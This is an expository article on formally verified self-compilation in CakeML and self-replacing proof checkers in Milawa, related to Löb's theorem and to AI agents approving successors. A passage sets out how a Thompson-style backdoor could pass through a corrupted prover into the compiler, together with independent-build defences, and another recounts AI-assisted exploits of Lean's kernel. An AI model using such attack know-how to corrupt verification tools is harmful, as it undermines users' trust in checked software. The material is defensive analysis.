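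Line 3 is the bootstrapping theorem. HOL4 evaluates compile on s in the same way as it would on a short program, though the calculation is very large. In one example, the developers gave HOL4 a function describing the whole system and the input `fun f x = x + 3; f 2;`. HOL4 derived a theorem stating that the system prints 5 for the second declaration. When the input is the compiler's own source, the theorem contains the compiler's complete code.

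In 2014, `compile` produced instructions for an imaginary machine, and a second translation, also proved correct, turned these into code for ordinary PC processors. Later versions of `compile` produce the final bytes directly.

In Goerigk's example, the failure occurs when the builders compile their proved source with a compiler executable. CakeML's bootstrap does not run a compiler executable on s. Line 6 also implies that running e on s produces e again, unless it runs out of memory. This is the usual recompilation test, but the developers do not need it as evidence because they have already proved what the result must be.

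Kumar and colleagues believed theirs was the first formally verified compiler to compile itself. The VLISP project had earlier bootstrapped a Scheme compiler, with proofs that were rigorous but not formal.

### The correctness theorem in full

A correct compiler is not much use if somebody loads its output into memory wrongly. The 2014 developers therefore put the compiler inside a larger program that reads a declaration, compiles it, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Programmers call this a read-eval-print loop, or REPL. The final theorem covers the machine code of the whole loop. Let i be the text that the user types, and let r be any run of the processor that starts in a proper initial state with this code in memory and i as its input. With simpler names than the developers use, the theorem is:

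```
  (∃l, o.  Ends(r, o)    ∧  MayEnd(l, i, o))
∨ (∃l, o.  RunsOn(r, o)  ∧  MayRunOn(l, i, o))
∨ OutOfMemory(r)
```

Here o is the printed output. Ends(r, o) means that the run finishes after printing o, and RunsOn(r, o) means that it prints o and then continues forever. MayEnd and MayRunOn express what the definition of the CakeML language permits for a given input. In words, one of three things happens:

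- The machine finishes, and its output is one that the language definition permits for that input.
- The machine prints some output and then runs forever, and the definition permits that output followed by an endless run.
- The machine stops with an out-of-memory error.

The `l` in the formula is a list that records which declarations the type checker rejected. By 2014 the developers had proved that the checker never accepts a bad program, but they only later proved that it accepts every good one. The 2014 system might therefore have rejected a valid program, but it could not have run one and printed a wrong answer.

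The developers wanted to prove the theorem by following a program's execution to its end, but some programs never end. So they gave each program an imaginary clock that loses one tick at every function call. The clock exists only in the proof, not in the machine code. They then proved that if the source program uses up a clock of n ticks, its compiled version does too. A source program that never finishes uses up any clock, however large. If its compiled version finished after k ticks, it would not use up a clock of k + 1, which contradicts what they had proved. So the compiled version never finishes either.

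The theorem allows for running out of memory because CakeML sets no limit on the size of a number or a list, whereas every real computer does. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls this allowance an "irritating get-out clause". The theorem rules out wrong answers, but a system that always stopped with an out-of-memory error before doing anything would still satisfy it.

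To deal with this, CakeML's developers wrote a second definition of the language that also tracks memory use. With it, a programmer can prove that a particular program never needs more than a certain amount of memory, and so will not stop early for lack of memory on a machine that has that amount.

### From one processor to six

The first CakeML compiler was simple and produced rather slow code. Its code computed a Fibonacci number 2.2 times as fast as OCaml's interpreter, while code from OCaml's own compiler was 7.9 times as fast as the interpreter. CakeML's code sorted a list more slowly than the interpreter did.

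Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe an almost complete rewrite of the compiler. The new version passed programs through twelve intermediate languages, each removing or adding some feature, so that each proof had to deal with only one kind of change. The early stages removed modules and pattern matching, later ones set the layout of data in memory, and the last ones assigned values to the processor's registers. Myreen reports that the resulting code runs about as fast as code from other ML compilers.

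| | 2014 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate languages | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Types of processor | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| When compilation happens | As the user types each declaration | Before the program runs | Before the program runs, and also during the run on x86-64 |

By the time of Kumar's thesis, the CakeML project contained about 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof tools, not counting HOL4's own libraries. Tan and colleagues write that the compiler's design had to suit the proof from the start. They think proving an ordinary compiler correct would be possible in theory but would take a prohibitive amount of work.

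The compile function can also fail to produce code. It rejects programs with syntax or type errors, and it stops if a jump within the machine code is too long for the processor's instruction format. Tan and colleagues compiled all their benchmark programs for every supported type of processor without exceeding the jump limit.

### Adding new code while a program runs

The rewritten compiler translated whole programs in advance, so CakeML lost its read-eval-print loop. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), Sewell, Myreen and colleagues restored it by adding Eval, an operation that lets a running CakeML program compile and run new source code. Eval calls a copy of the compiler inside the running program, places the new machine code in memory after the existing code, and jumps to it. Old and new code can call each other's functions.

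This is easy to program but was hard to fit into the proof. The proof covers a program's translation through all eight intermediate languages, each with its own definition of what a program means. The new code arrives as finished machine code, but its bytes need a meaning even in, say, the third intermediate language, where there is no machine code yet.

The developers' solution is an *oracle*, an imaginary list of all the programs that Eval will run. Like the clock, it appears only in the proof. When Eval runs a block of bytes, the definition of the intermediate language takes the next program from the list and checks that compiling it produces exactly those bytes. It then treats running the bytes as running that program. Such a list exists because CakeML programs are deterministic once their inputs are fixed, so one could in principle list every program Eval will run in advance.

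The guarantee is incomplete. Eval works only on Linux with x86-64 processors. The program must ask the operating system for permission to run newly written memory, and some processors also have to clear old instructions from their caches. The model of the computer doesn't include permissions or caches, so the code for these steps is unproved. The new read-eval-print loop also reads some data from a file when it starts, and the theorem assumes that it reads the right data.

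The developers wanted Eval mainly for Candle, a verified theorem prover whose users write their own proof procedures as they work.

### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

CakeML is a compiler that compiles itself and comes with a proof of its own correctness. Its developers used one logic throughout and did not have to weaken it for the next version. Löb's theorem may seem to rule this out, because an agent that acts on proofs in some logic cannot show, in the same logic, that everything its successor proves is true.

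The self-application happens in line 4 of the argument above:

- For every valid program p, compile(p) implements p.
- Therefore compile(s) implements s.

Logicians call this step instantiation. If a theorem holds for every program p, it holds for the compiler's own source just as it does for a program that computes factorials. Similarly, a proof that a sorting program can sort every list of words also applies to the list of words in the program's own source. This creates no paradox, because the proof doesn't depend on which words are in the list.

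Löb's theorem concerns formulas of the form □A → A, where □A means that the logic contains a proof of A. None of the six lines contains □. The correctness theorem compares the behaviour of two programs and isn't about proofs. Its proof shows, for each construct of the language, that the machine code behaves correctly.

The compiler does not prove anything either. It only outputs machine code, which CakeML's developers proved in HOL4 would be correct before the compiler ever ran. The proof-seeking agent had to get from □Safe(b), meaning there is a proof that action b is safe, to Safe(b). CakeML's developers never have to take such a step, because they prove the counterpart of Safe(b) directly, for all programs at once.

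In line 3, HOL4 calculates through a sequence of logical inferences that ends with the equation compile(s) = e. The proof can then use this equation without a reflection principle, because no step infers that the equation is true from the fact that HOL4 has proved it. A person who reads the theorem and believes it does make that inference, but outside the logic, as with any other HOL4 theorem.

Suppose the developers write a new compiler, s₂, and prove it correct in HOL4. They can run e on s₂ to get an executable, e₂. The correctness theorem, with s₂ in place of p, shows that e₂ implements s₂ and is therefore a correct compiler. They can build e₃ from s₃ in the same way, and so on for as many versions as they like. Every version can be proved correct in the same logic, whereas the agents have to move to a weaker theory each time, from T₅ to T₄ and then T₃.

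However, each version needs a new proof about its source, which people have to write using HOL4. The compiler can't produce or check that proof. If the developers skip the proof for s₂, e will still translate s₂ faithfully, including any mistakes.

The correctness theorem also covers programs that nobody has written yet, including those that Eval will compile during some future run. Fallenstein and Soares argued that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in general terms because it cannot foresee the successor's actions. CakeML's developers also reason in general terms, and they succeed because they can check the property they need against the rules of a fixed programming language. They need to show only that the compiler's output behaves as its input specifies, which is a far more modest property than the safety of an action.

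Löb's theorem would matter for a compiler that accepted new optimisations from its users, provided that each came with a HOL proof that it was correct. To prove in HOL, once and for all, that this compiler is correct, the developers would need to show that every optimisation with such a proof really is correct. They would need □A → A (if HOL proves A, then A is true) for every statement A that says an optimisation is correct, and by Löb's theorem HOL can prove this only for those A that it already proves. CakeML avoids the problem because its optimisations are fixed and HOL4 has checked each one in advance.

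### CompCert and newer verified compilers

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built with the prover Coq, now called Rocq. Tan and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Xuejun Yang and others systematically tested C compilers and found bugs in all of them, though none in the verified part of CompCert.

Kumar suggests judging a verified compiler by how much of the path from source text to machine code its proof covers, how realistic its source language is, and whether the proof is about the compiler as an algorithm, as a program, or as the machine code that runs. CompCert's proof is about the algorithm. To get something they can run, its developers use Coq to generate OCaml code from the algorithm, then compile that code with the ordinary OCaml compiler. CompCert's users therefore rely on the OCaml compiler, and a trusting-trust attack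 there could corrupt CompCert without affecting its proof. This is the situation Goerigk described.

CompCert's record suggests that this gap matters little for accidental bugs. Most compiler bugs are errors in the algorithm, especially in optimisations, and a proof about the algorithm removes those. A bug in the OCaml compiler is unlikely to damage CompCert without anyone noticing. The gap matters much more for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can design a fault to do exactly that. Kumar and colleagues see the two projects as complementary, since CompCert has concentrated on optimisation and a mainstream language, and CakeML on leaving as little as possible to trust.

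Other projects now build on CakeML instead of repeating its work. CakeML's website lists PureCake (for a language like Haskell), Pancake (for low-level systems programming) and Kalas (for programs that describe how several computers interact). *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) adds a compiler for Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and a tool tries to prove that it does.

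These compilers inherit CakeML's guarantee for the later stages of translation, but the weak point tends to be at the beginning. *Misquoted No More* (2026) observes that the proofs in work connecting Dafny and the prover Isabelle/HOL to CakeML concern formal models of those languages, and that no formal argument connects the models to the languages themselves. If the model of Dafny differs from the real tool's behavior, a program could pass Dafny's checks and still behave unexpectedly after a correct translation.

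Joining separate proofs into one theorem has also been slow. CertiCoq translates programs from Rocq's own language into C, which CompCert can then compile. CertiCoq's developers have proved its parts correct, but according to the Dafny paper they were still working on a single theorem for the whole in 2025. *Misquoted No More* describes two compilers for verified programs in the language F\*. Both compilers come with security proofs but still rely on an unproved translation into OCaml.

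### What CakeML's users still have to trust

The theorem about e is a statement in HOL4 about a model of a computer. Several things must be right for it to hold of a real machine:

- **The prover.** HOL4's kernel has about 1,000 lines. An ordinary compiler for Standard ML, which nobody has proved correct, turns HOL4 into the executable that the developers run.
- **The copying.** Some program has to take the bytes out of the theorem and write them to a file.
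- **The start-up code.** The 2014 developers put the machine code inside a 30-line C program that sets aside memory and handles single characters of input and output. They compiled it with a standard C compiler, so that compiler is in the trusted base too, along with the linker and the operating system's loader.
- **The model of the processor.** It covers only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs and treats memory as one simple block. It is based on an earlier model that researchers had tested against real chips.
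- **The definition of CakeML.** The developers expect CakeML programs to give the same results on other Standard ML systems, but they have not proved that their definition agrees with the official one.
- **The operating system and the hardware.** The proof assumes that they run the code as the model describes.

Some of these can shrink. A user who writes a program as equations in HOL4 and has the tool translate it, as the developers did with the compiler, does not have to rely on the definition of CakeML. The proof uses that definition only in an intermediate step, so even if it were odd in some way, the theorem relating the user's equations to the final machine code would still hold.

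The hardware assumption can also shrink. Andreas Lööw designed a small processor called Silver and proved that its circuit description implements its instructions correctly. With Silver as a compiler target, the developers proved theorems linking a program's specification to the circuit description. They still have to trust whoever turns that description into a physical chip. Hardly anyone runs CakeML on Silver, and ordinary processors still require the original hardware assumption.

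### Where a Thompson-style backdoor could hide

CakeML's developers build each new version by evaluating the compiler in HOL4, so a corrupt copy of CakeML can't insert a backdoor into the next version, as Thompson's compiler could. Kumar explains that an attacker would have to corrupt HOL4 instead, and could do so in two ways. The corrupted prover could detect when it is evaluating CakeML's compiler and derive a false equation, compile(s) = e\*, where e\* is the corrupt code. Or it could derive the true equation and then substitute e\* when someone exports the bytes to a file.

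Kumar thinks the second way is perhaps simpler, and it is also more troubling. The kernel checks the proof of the theorem but doesn't check the file containing the compiler, so someone could read all 1,000 lines of the kernel, find no mistakes, and still receive a corrupt compiler.

The attacker would not have to change HOL4's source either. If the Standard ML compiler that builds HOL4 contained a trusting-trust attack, it could recognise HOL4's source, just as Thompson's compiler recognised `login`, and add the code that makes the substitution. The backdoor would then pass from the Standard ML compiler to HOL4 and from HOL4 to CakeML, even though the source of all three was clean. CakeML's developers have closed Goerigk's gap for their compiler, but the same gap remains in the prover.

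This attack would be harder to carry out than Thompson's because its code has to find the right place in a large prover and replace a compiler whose machine code changes with every version. The attack is still possible, so Kumar recommends checking the proofs with independent software. HOL4 can in principle record every basic inference in a format called OpenTheory, which other provers can read. When Kumar wrote, the records of a calculation as large as compile(s) were too big for this to be practical without better tools.

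A check similar to DDC takes less work. Because compile is a mathematical function, compile(s) has exactly one value. Two people could build HOL4 with unrelated Standard ML compilers on different machines, repeat the evaluation, and compare the resulting files byte by byte. If the files differed, at least one of the systems would be faulty or corrupt.

A tester could also produce one side of the comparison without HOL4. If CakeML programs run correctly on ordinary Standard ML systems, the tester could use one of those systems as the trusted compiler and apply DDC to the bytes from HOL4. The two routes would then share very little apart from the source.

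Most people who try CakeML will do none of this. The project's website offers a ready-made executable, and people who download it are protected by the theorem only if the file contains the bytes the theorem is about.

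## Milawa: a theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker. In CakeML, by contrast, the compiler changes from version to version, but HOL4, which checks the proofs about it, stays the same. Milawa starts with a very simple checker and replaces it with a more powerful one ten times, each time only after the current checker accepts a proof about the new one. This makes Milawa the closest working example of a reasoner that approves its own successors.

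In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) set out to build a prover like ACL2, which Goerigk used, without having to trust all of its code. ACL2 takes large steps, such as simplifying a whole formula at once, and a mistake in the code for any of them could let it "prove" something false. Provers in the LCF style avoid this risk by sending every basic step through a small kernel, which can be slow. Davis's prover, Milawa, also has a small kernel, but it can take large steps because its users prove the code for those steps correct before the kernel relies on it. This technique is called reflection, and Harrison thought nobody had yet needed it in practice.

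### A checker written in its own logic

Milawa's logic deals with whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and with functions that users define on them by equations. Nearly every definition is also a program in a simple form of Lisp. The proof checker is one of these functions, and it tests whether each step of a proof follows one of the logic's basic rules. Because the checker is defined in the logic, people can use Milawa to prove theorems about it. Davis and Myreen note in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) that Gödel wrote a proof checker for his incompleteness theorem before electronic computers existed.

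The kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of them make up the checker, and much of the rest is a loop that carries out commands. Some commands define functions, and one makes the kernel check a proof and record the theorem. The `switch` command names a new function, which the kernel then uses to check all later proofs.

The kernel obeys this command only if the user has already proved a theorem called the *fidelity claim*. Write New(x) for "the new checker accepts x as a proof" and Level1(p) for "the original checker accepts p as a proof". Slightly simplified, the claim is:

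∀x. New(x) → ∃p. (Level1(p) ∧ conclusion(p) = conclusion(x))

Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept.

The current checker verifies the proof that a new checker accepts only formulas provable in the original checker, Level 1. To install Level 3, for example, the user gives Level 2 a proof that every formula Level 3 accepts also has a Level 1 proof.

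Nobody has to produce that Level 1 proof, which could be too long for any computer to store. Moore, who supervised Davis's dissertation, stresses in *Milawa*, a talk about Davis's work, that it is enough to prove that such a proof exists.

### One replacement, step by step

Level 2 adds 26 rules to those of Level 1. One of them allows a user who has proved "A or B" to conclude "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it has two others that together do the same job:

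- *Propositional schema:* for any formula A, conclude ¬A ∨ A.
- *Cut:* from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, conclude B ∨ C.

A Level 1 proof that swaps the two sides goes like this:

1. A ∨ B, which the user has already proved.
2. ¬A ∨ A, by the propositional schema.
3. B ∨ A, from lines 1 and 2 by cut, with A in place of C.

Level 2 skips line 2. It checks only that the earlier formula has the form "A or B" and that the new one has the same two parts in the opposite order.

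To justify this shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of A ∨ B and adds the missing steps. He proved that its output always has the form of a proof, that it ends in B ∨ A, and that Level 1 accepts every step.

The fidelity claim then follows by induction on the length of proofs. Suppose Level 2 accepts a proof whose last step is a swap. The part before that step is a shorter Level 2 proof of A ∨ B, so by the induction hypothesis A ∨ B has a Level 1 proof. Davis's function turns that proof into a Level 1 proof of B ∨ A. Each of the other 25 rules has its own function, and steps that Level 1 already allows need no expansion.

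Suppose someone proposes an unsound rule that concludes A from A ∨ B. Level 1 can prove "0 = 1 or 0 = 0" because 0 = 0 is true. The new rule would turn this into a proof of 0 = 1, which has no Level 1 proof if the logic is consistent. The fidelity claim would then be false, so a sound logic could not prove it and the kernel would reject the switch.

A swap saves very little, but another of Level 2's rules replaces eight Level 1 steps with one, and long proofs use such rules constantly. The proof of Level 2's fidelity is large because it can use only Level 1 steps. It includes 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB, though about 80% of its definitions and theorems are general groundwork. Davis and Myreen write that early in the project there were serious doubts about whether anyone could produce it.

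### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

Later levels add larger steps, and Level 11 can apply whole sequences of proof procedures as a single step. To measure the benefit, Davis and Myreen had the system build a proof of the same theorem at every level and counted the Lisp ordered pairs in each proof. The theorem is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (millions of pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
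|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules | Not finished; used over 25 GB | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Keeping track of assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Splitting goals into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Case splitting with automatic tidying | 222 | 1,874 |
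| 8 | The main steps of rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof procedures | 27 | 163 |

Checking the proof takes almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11. The speedup would differ for other theorems, since a level helps only with proofs that use its new rules.

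The levels in between are there because a proof going straight from Level 1 to Level 11, though logically possible, would be too big to build. Davis chose each level so that proving its fidelity was just feasible at the level below.

Davis found these proofs with the Level 11 prover, before anyone had grounds to trust it, and then mechanically translated each one into steps that the level below accepts. A fault in the Level 11 prover could only have led to a bad proof, which the lower checker would reject, so the method is not circular. Davis did not want to use Level 11 to verify itself, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

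The proofs that take Milawa from Level 1 to Level 11 contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 GB. Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, report that the kernel checks them in 16 hours on an ordinary Lisp system.

The fidelity claim rules out any gain in logical strength. Suppose a new checker accepts everything that Level 1 accepts and also treats "Milawa's logic is consistent" as an axiom. The axiom is true, and the new checker would never prove anything false. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Level 1 cannot prove this axiom. The new checker therefore accepts a formula that Level 1 cannot prove, which violates the fidelity claim. A reasoner needs a different condition to approve a checker that is sound but stronger.

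The claim also doesn't ensure that a new checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install.

### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Write □₁A for "Level 1 accepts some proof of A" and □₂A for the same statement about Level 2. Two formulas look similar here:

- Fidelity: □₂A → □₁A
- Reflection: □₂A → A

Milawa's logic proves fidelity for every formula A, but it cannot prove reflection (□₂A → A) for every A unless it is inconsistent. Level 2 accepts every Level 1 proof, so □₁A → □₂A. Combined with reflection, this would give □₁A → A for every A, and by Löb's theorem the logic would then prove every formula.

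Fidelity causes no such trouble because it has a □ on both sides. It compares what two programs accept, so proving it is like proving that a fast sorting program always gives the same result as a slow one. The proof never goes from "A is provable" to "A is true".

The proof-seeking agent described by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could likewise show that its successor's actions satisfy □Safe(b), but it needed to show Safe(b). Milawa's kernel requires only the counterpart of □Safe(b).

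An agent that followed Milawa's rule could approve a successor that finds proofs faster, and that successor could approve another, and so on indefinitely. All eleven of Milawa's levels prove exactly the same theorems, so there is no descent like the one from T₅ to T₀. But the agent would know only that its successor's actions are ones it could have proved safe itself. It would need a separate reason to believe that actions it can prove safe are in fact safe.

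### What Milawa cannot prove about its own switch

Once Level 1 accepts a proof of Level 2's fidelity, the kernel switches to Level 2. Switching means treating Level 2 as faithful because Level 1 has proved that it is. For a single checker, anyone who already believes what Milawa proves will accept this.

A general guarantee for the `switch` command is harder to prove, because it must show, for every checker a user might submit, that if Milawa proves the checker's fidelity claim, then the claim is true. Each of these implications is a reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem Milawa can prove it only if it already proves the fidelity claim itself. The general argument therefore has to be made in another logic.

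That argument must show that Milawa's logic is sound, because consistency is not enough. Suppose someone adds a false axiom stating that Milawa's original axioms contradict each other. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged logic is still consistent if the original one was. But contradictory axioms prove everything, so the enlarged logic proves that every formula has a Level 1 proof. It can therefore prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any formula while those axioms are in force. The kernel would install this checker, which would then accept 0 = 1.

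The fidelity claim also concerns only the new checker's definition in the logic, but the kernel runs the corresponding Lisp program, so the two must agree. Most definitions translate directly into Lisp. Some functions, such as one that returns a proof of any provable formula, are described in the logic without a way to compute them. For these, the kernel creates a Lisp version that stops with an error.

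### Proving the kernel sound in HOL4

Davis originally relied on people reading the kernel and the description of its logic. He and Magnus Myreen later replaced this review with proofs in HOL4.

They first proved Milawa's logic sound in HOL, which can serve as the meta-logic because it is considerably stronger. They defined what it means for a Milawa formula to be true and proved that each of the logic's 13 rules leads only to true formulas. The induction rule required the most interesting argument.

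They then proved that the kernel's 1,700 lines follow those rules. As part of this, they proved that the kernel's test for `switch` is strict enough that any checker a user manages to install accepts only formulas that follow from the rules of the logic.

Finally, they needed a Lisp system that runs the kernel correctly. An ordinary one has tens of megabytes of source code, far more than anyone had verified, so they wrote a small one called Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code, all verified in HOL4. Jitawa compiles each function to machine code as soon as the user defines it, so new checkers run at a reasonable speed.

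Together, these results give a single theorem. Let r be any run of Jitawa that starts in a proper state with enough memory, loads Milawa's kernel and then processes some input i. For every i:

Error(r) ∨ ∀A. (PrintsAsTheorem(r, A) → True(A))

The theorem guarantees that Milawa always stops, and that it either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas as theorems, no matter what the input contains or how often Milawa replaces its checker.

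A program that only reported an error would also satisfy this theorem, as with CakeML's allowance for running out of memory. Davis and Myreen could rule this out by running the system. Jitawa took Milawa through all its replacements without stopping with an error. The run took five days, about eight times as long as a good ordinary Lisp system needs.

The proof revealed two minor bugs in the kernel. A table of functions lacked an entry, and the kernel accepted some definitions with badly formed lists of parameters. Davis and Myreen could not see how to use either bug to prove something false. But the kernel was meant to be obviously correct, many careful people had read it, and both bugs appeared in the text of the dissertation.

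Davis and Myreen estimate that they spent about four person-years on Milawa and Jitawa. Users still have to trust HOL4 and whatever runs it, the processor model, the operating system, and a few hundred lines of unverified code that start Jitawa. They must also trust that the definition of truth for Milawa's formulas is the intended one.

### Candle, a verified prover with a fixed kernel

In 2015 Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify. The obvious candidate was HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic with a kernel of only about 400 lines. Kumar had built a verified kernel for the same logic, designed to run on CakeML. In 2022 Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar presented Candle, a complete verified copy of HOL Light. Their theorem also covers the machine code, and states that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

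Candle also runs on CakeML. Its users' proof procedures are ordinary programs that must build their theorems through the kernel, as in any LCF-style prover, so they need no fidelity proofs. Milawa's users do extra work in advance so that the kernel can accept a large step without breaking it down.

Milawa's users can replace its checker from within the system, under a rule that has been proved safe once and for all. Candle's developers, by contrast, change its kernel from outside the system, using HOL4. Slides by Myreen (2024) include a paper on one such change, which adds a fast function for calculations.

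HOL4's logic is less of an advantage in verifying Candle than it was for Davis and Myreen in verifying Milawa, because HOL4 and Candle both implement higher-order logic. By Gödel's theorem, HOL4 cannot prove that this logic is sound without some extra assumption. Harrison met the same limit in earlier work on HOL Light. Ordinary HOL was enough to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed, but to prove ordinary HOL itself consistent he had to add an axiom to the system he used for the proof.

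### When a checker accepts a false proof

Several recent bugs in Lean, a prover popular with mathematicians, show that checkers need this kind of attention. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a fault in its kernel that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit the fault to get any statement accepted. Such a program already had cruder ways to do this, and the fault did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

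A more serious bug came to light a few days later. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of this conjecture that Lean accepted. A forum post by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had AI assistance and that the proof exploited how the kernel handles certain complicated data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

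Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how the false proof also passed a second, independent checker called Nanoda. According to Lean's release notes, Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, because a mistaken proof is unlikely to run into a different fault in each, but less well against an attacker who knows which checkers will be used and can look for a fault in both. Wheeler's advice to compiler testers, to choose the second program after the attack or keep it secret, also applies here.

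A checker can also accept a false proof because of a fault outside its kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical short proof of the theorem as correct. The cause was a low-level function for cutting up text, which the security company had been examining with GPT-5.6. Reading every line of Lean's kernel would not have revealed the fault. Davis and Myreen had verified Jitawa to deal with the same general weakness, since even a correct checker is unreliable if the software it runs on can give wrong answers.

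## Higher-order logic reasoning about itself: the price of repeated self-replacement

Milawa's rule ensures only that a new checker proves nothing the original could not. To know that a successor is safe, and not just provably safe, one must also infer that what has been proved is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent logic can make this inference in general for its own proofs. Researchers from the CakeML project and MIRI worked out which extra assumptions would allow it, and tried the approach in a theorem prover. They used higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4, HOL Light and Candle, to reason about a copy of the same logic. The argument needs a series of assumptions about very large infinite sets, with one more for each replacement it covers.

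### How large a universe HOL needs

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison addressed the question "Who checks the checker?" He wrote a detailed model of HOL Light's 400-line kernel in HOL Light's own logic. He then proved HOL consistent by adding an axiom to that logic that assumes a larger universe of objects. He needed no new axiom to prove the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity, which assumes that infinitely many objects exist.

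Every object in HOL has a type. The type `bool` contains two truth values, the type `ind` contains unspecified "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. To prove HOL consistent, logicians construct a *model*, which assigns a set to each type so that all the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones. A contradiction cannot be true in a model, so HOL cannot prove one.

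The axiom of infinity states that `ind` is infinite. Without it, `ind` can be interpreted as a set with one member. There are only finitely many functions from one finite set to another, so every type becomes a finite set, and all these sets together fit inside the whole numbers. Ordinary HOL has the whole numbers, so it can describe this model and prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent.

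The axiom requires the set for `ind` to be infinite, so we can use the whole numbers. Each function from whole numbers to truth values picks out a subset of them, so `ind → bool` has as many members as the whole numbers have subsets. Georg Cantor showed that a set always has more subsets than members, so `ind → bool` is larger than `ind`, `(ind → bool) → bool` is larger again, and the sequence never ends. Each of these types exists in HOL, but a universe that holds all of them must be larger than every one, and HOL cannot prove that anything so large exists.

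Harrison's new axiom supplies it by stating that some universe is larger than the set of whole numbers, and that whenever a set is smaller than this universe, the collection of that set's subsets is also smaller than the universe. Standard set theory proves that such a universe exists, so he saw nothing dubious in assuming it.

Proving a weakened logic consistent was still useful to Harrison because almost all the bugs that people had found in the code of HOL provers involved renaming variables, and those bugs led to contradictions whether or not `ind` was infinite. For example, a function might take a truth value called x and return some other object, also called x, whose type the user has left open. HOL treats these as two different variables because their types differ. If the user then sets the open type to `bool`, the two become one variable, and the function returns its input instead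 of ignoring it. The kernel has to detect this and rename one of the variables first. Harrison had worried most about the code that does this, and he proved that his model of it is correct.

A bug in HOL Light could in principle have let Harrison "prove" HOL Light correct, but he thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would turn up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a very different internal design. His verification did not cover the rules by which users define new constants and types, or a weakness in OCaml, the language of HOL Light, that let programs alter text inside objects the kernel was supposed to protect.

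### From sound rules to true conclusions

Ten years later, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, as a step towards Candle. They worked in HOL4 without adding any axioms. They represented the universe of sets as an unspecified type μ, and each theorem assumes that μ has a membership relation that obeys the usual laws of sets.

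A simple example that obeys these laws shows that they do not contradict one another. In it, every whole number is a set, and n is a member of m when the binary digit of m at position n, counting from zero on the right, is 1. In binary, 5 is 101, with ones at positions 0 and 2, so 5 is the set {0, 2}. The number 0 has no ones and is the empty set. Every number has finitely many ones, so the example has no infinite set. HOL cannot prove that an example with an infinite set exists without an extra assumption.

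Kumar and colleagues' main theorem is that every statement HOL's rules can prove is true in every model. Their proof does not assume that μ contains an infinite set. This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because the main theorem does not establish that HOL has a model. If HOL were inconsistent, it would have no models, and even 0 = 1 would count as "true in every model". To conclude that HOL never proves a contradiction, they needed at least one model, and to get it they had to assume that μ contains an infinite set. This assumption is about as strong as Harrison's, but they state it as an assumption instead of adding it to the prover as an axiom.

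In his dissertation, Kumar planned to have the verified kernel check the proof of its own correctness. He thought this would come closer to self-verification than any theorem prover had so far. The check would still not establish that the kernel is sound, because a flaw in a prover could be what makes it accept a wrong proof about itself.

### Making the copy mean the same as the original

A sentence can be true in a model without being true. For example, a model could make "version 2 is safe" true by giving the word "safe" some unintended meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar closed this gap in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They work in a meta-logic they call *outer HOL*. The object logic, *inner HOL*, is a description of HOL's formulas and proofs written in outer HOL. `Suc 3` is the number after 3 in outer HOL, but in inner HOL it is a piece of data made of two symbols, and a model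 assigns some member of μ to it.

They build a model in which every symbol has the meaning it has outside:

1. For each type in outer HOL, they choose a copy inside μ, which is a set with exactly one member for each object of the type. So 3 has a copy, and 4 has a different one.
2. They interpret each defined symbol as the copy of what it means outside. The symbol `Suc` becomes the function that takes the copy of 3 to the copy of 4.
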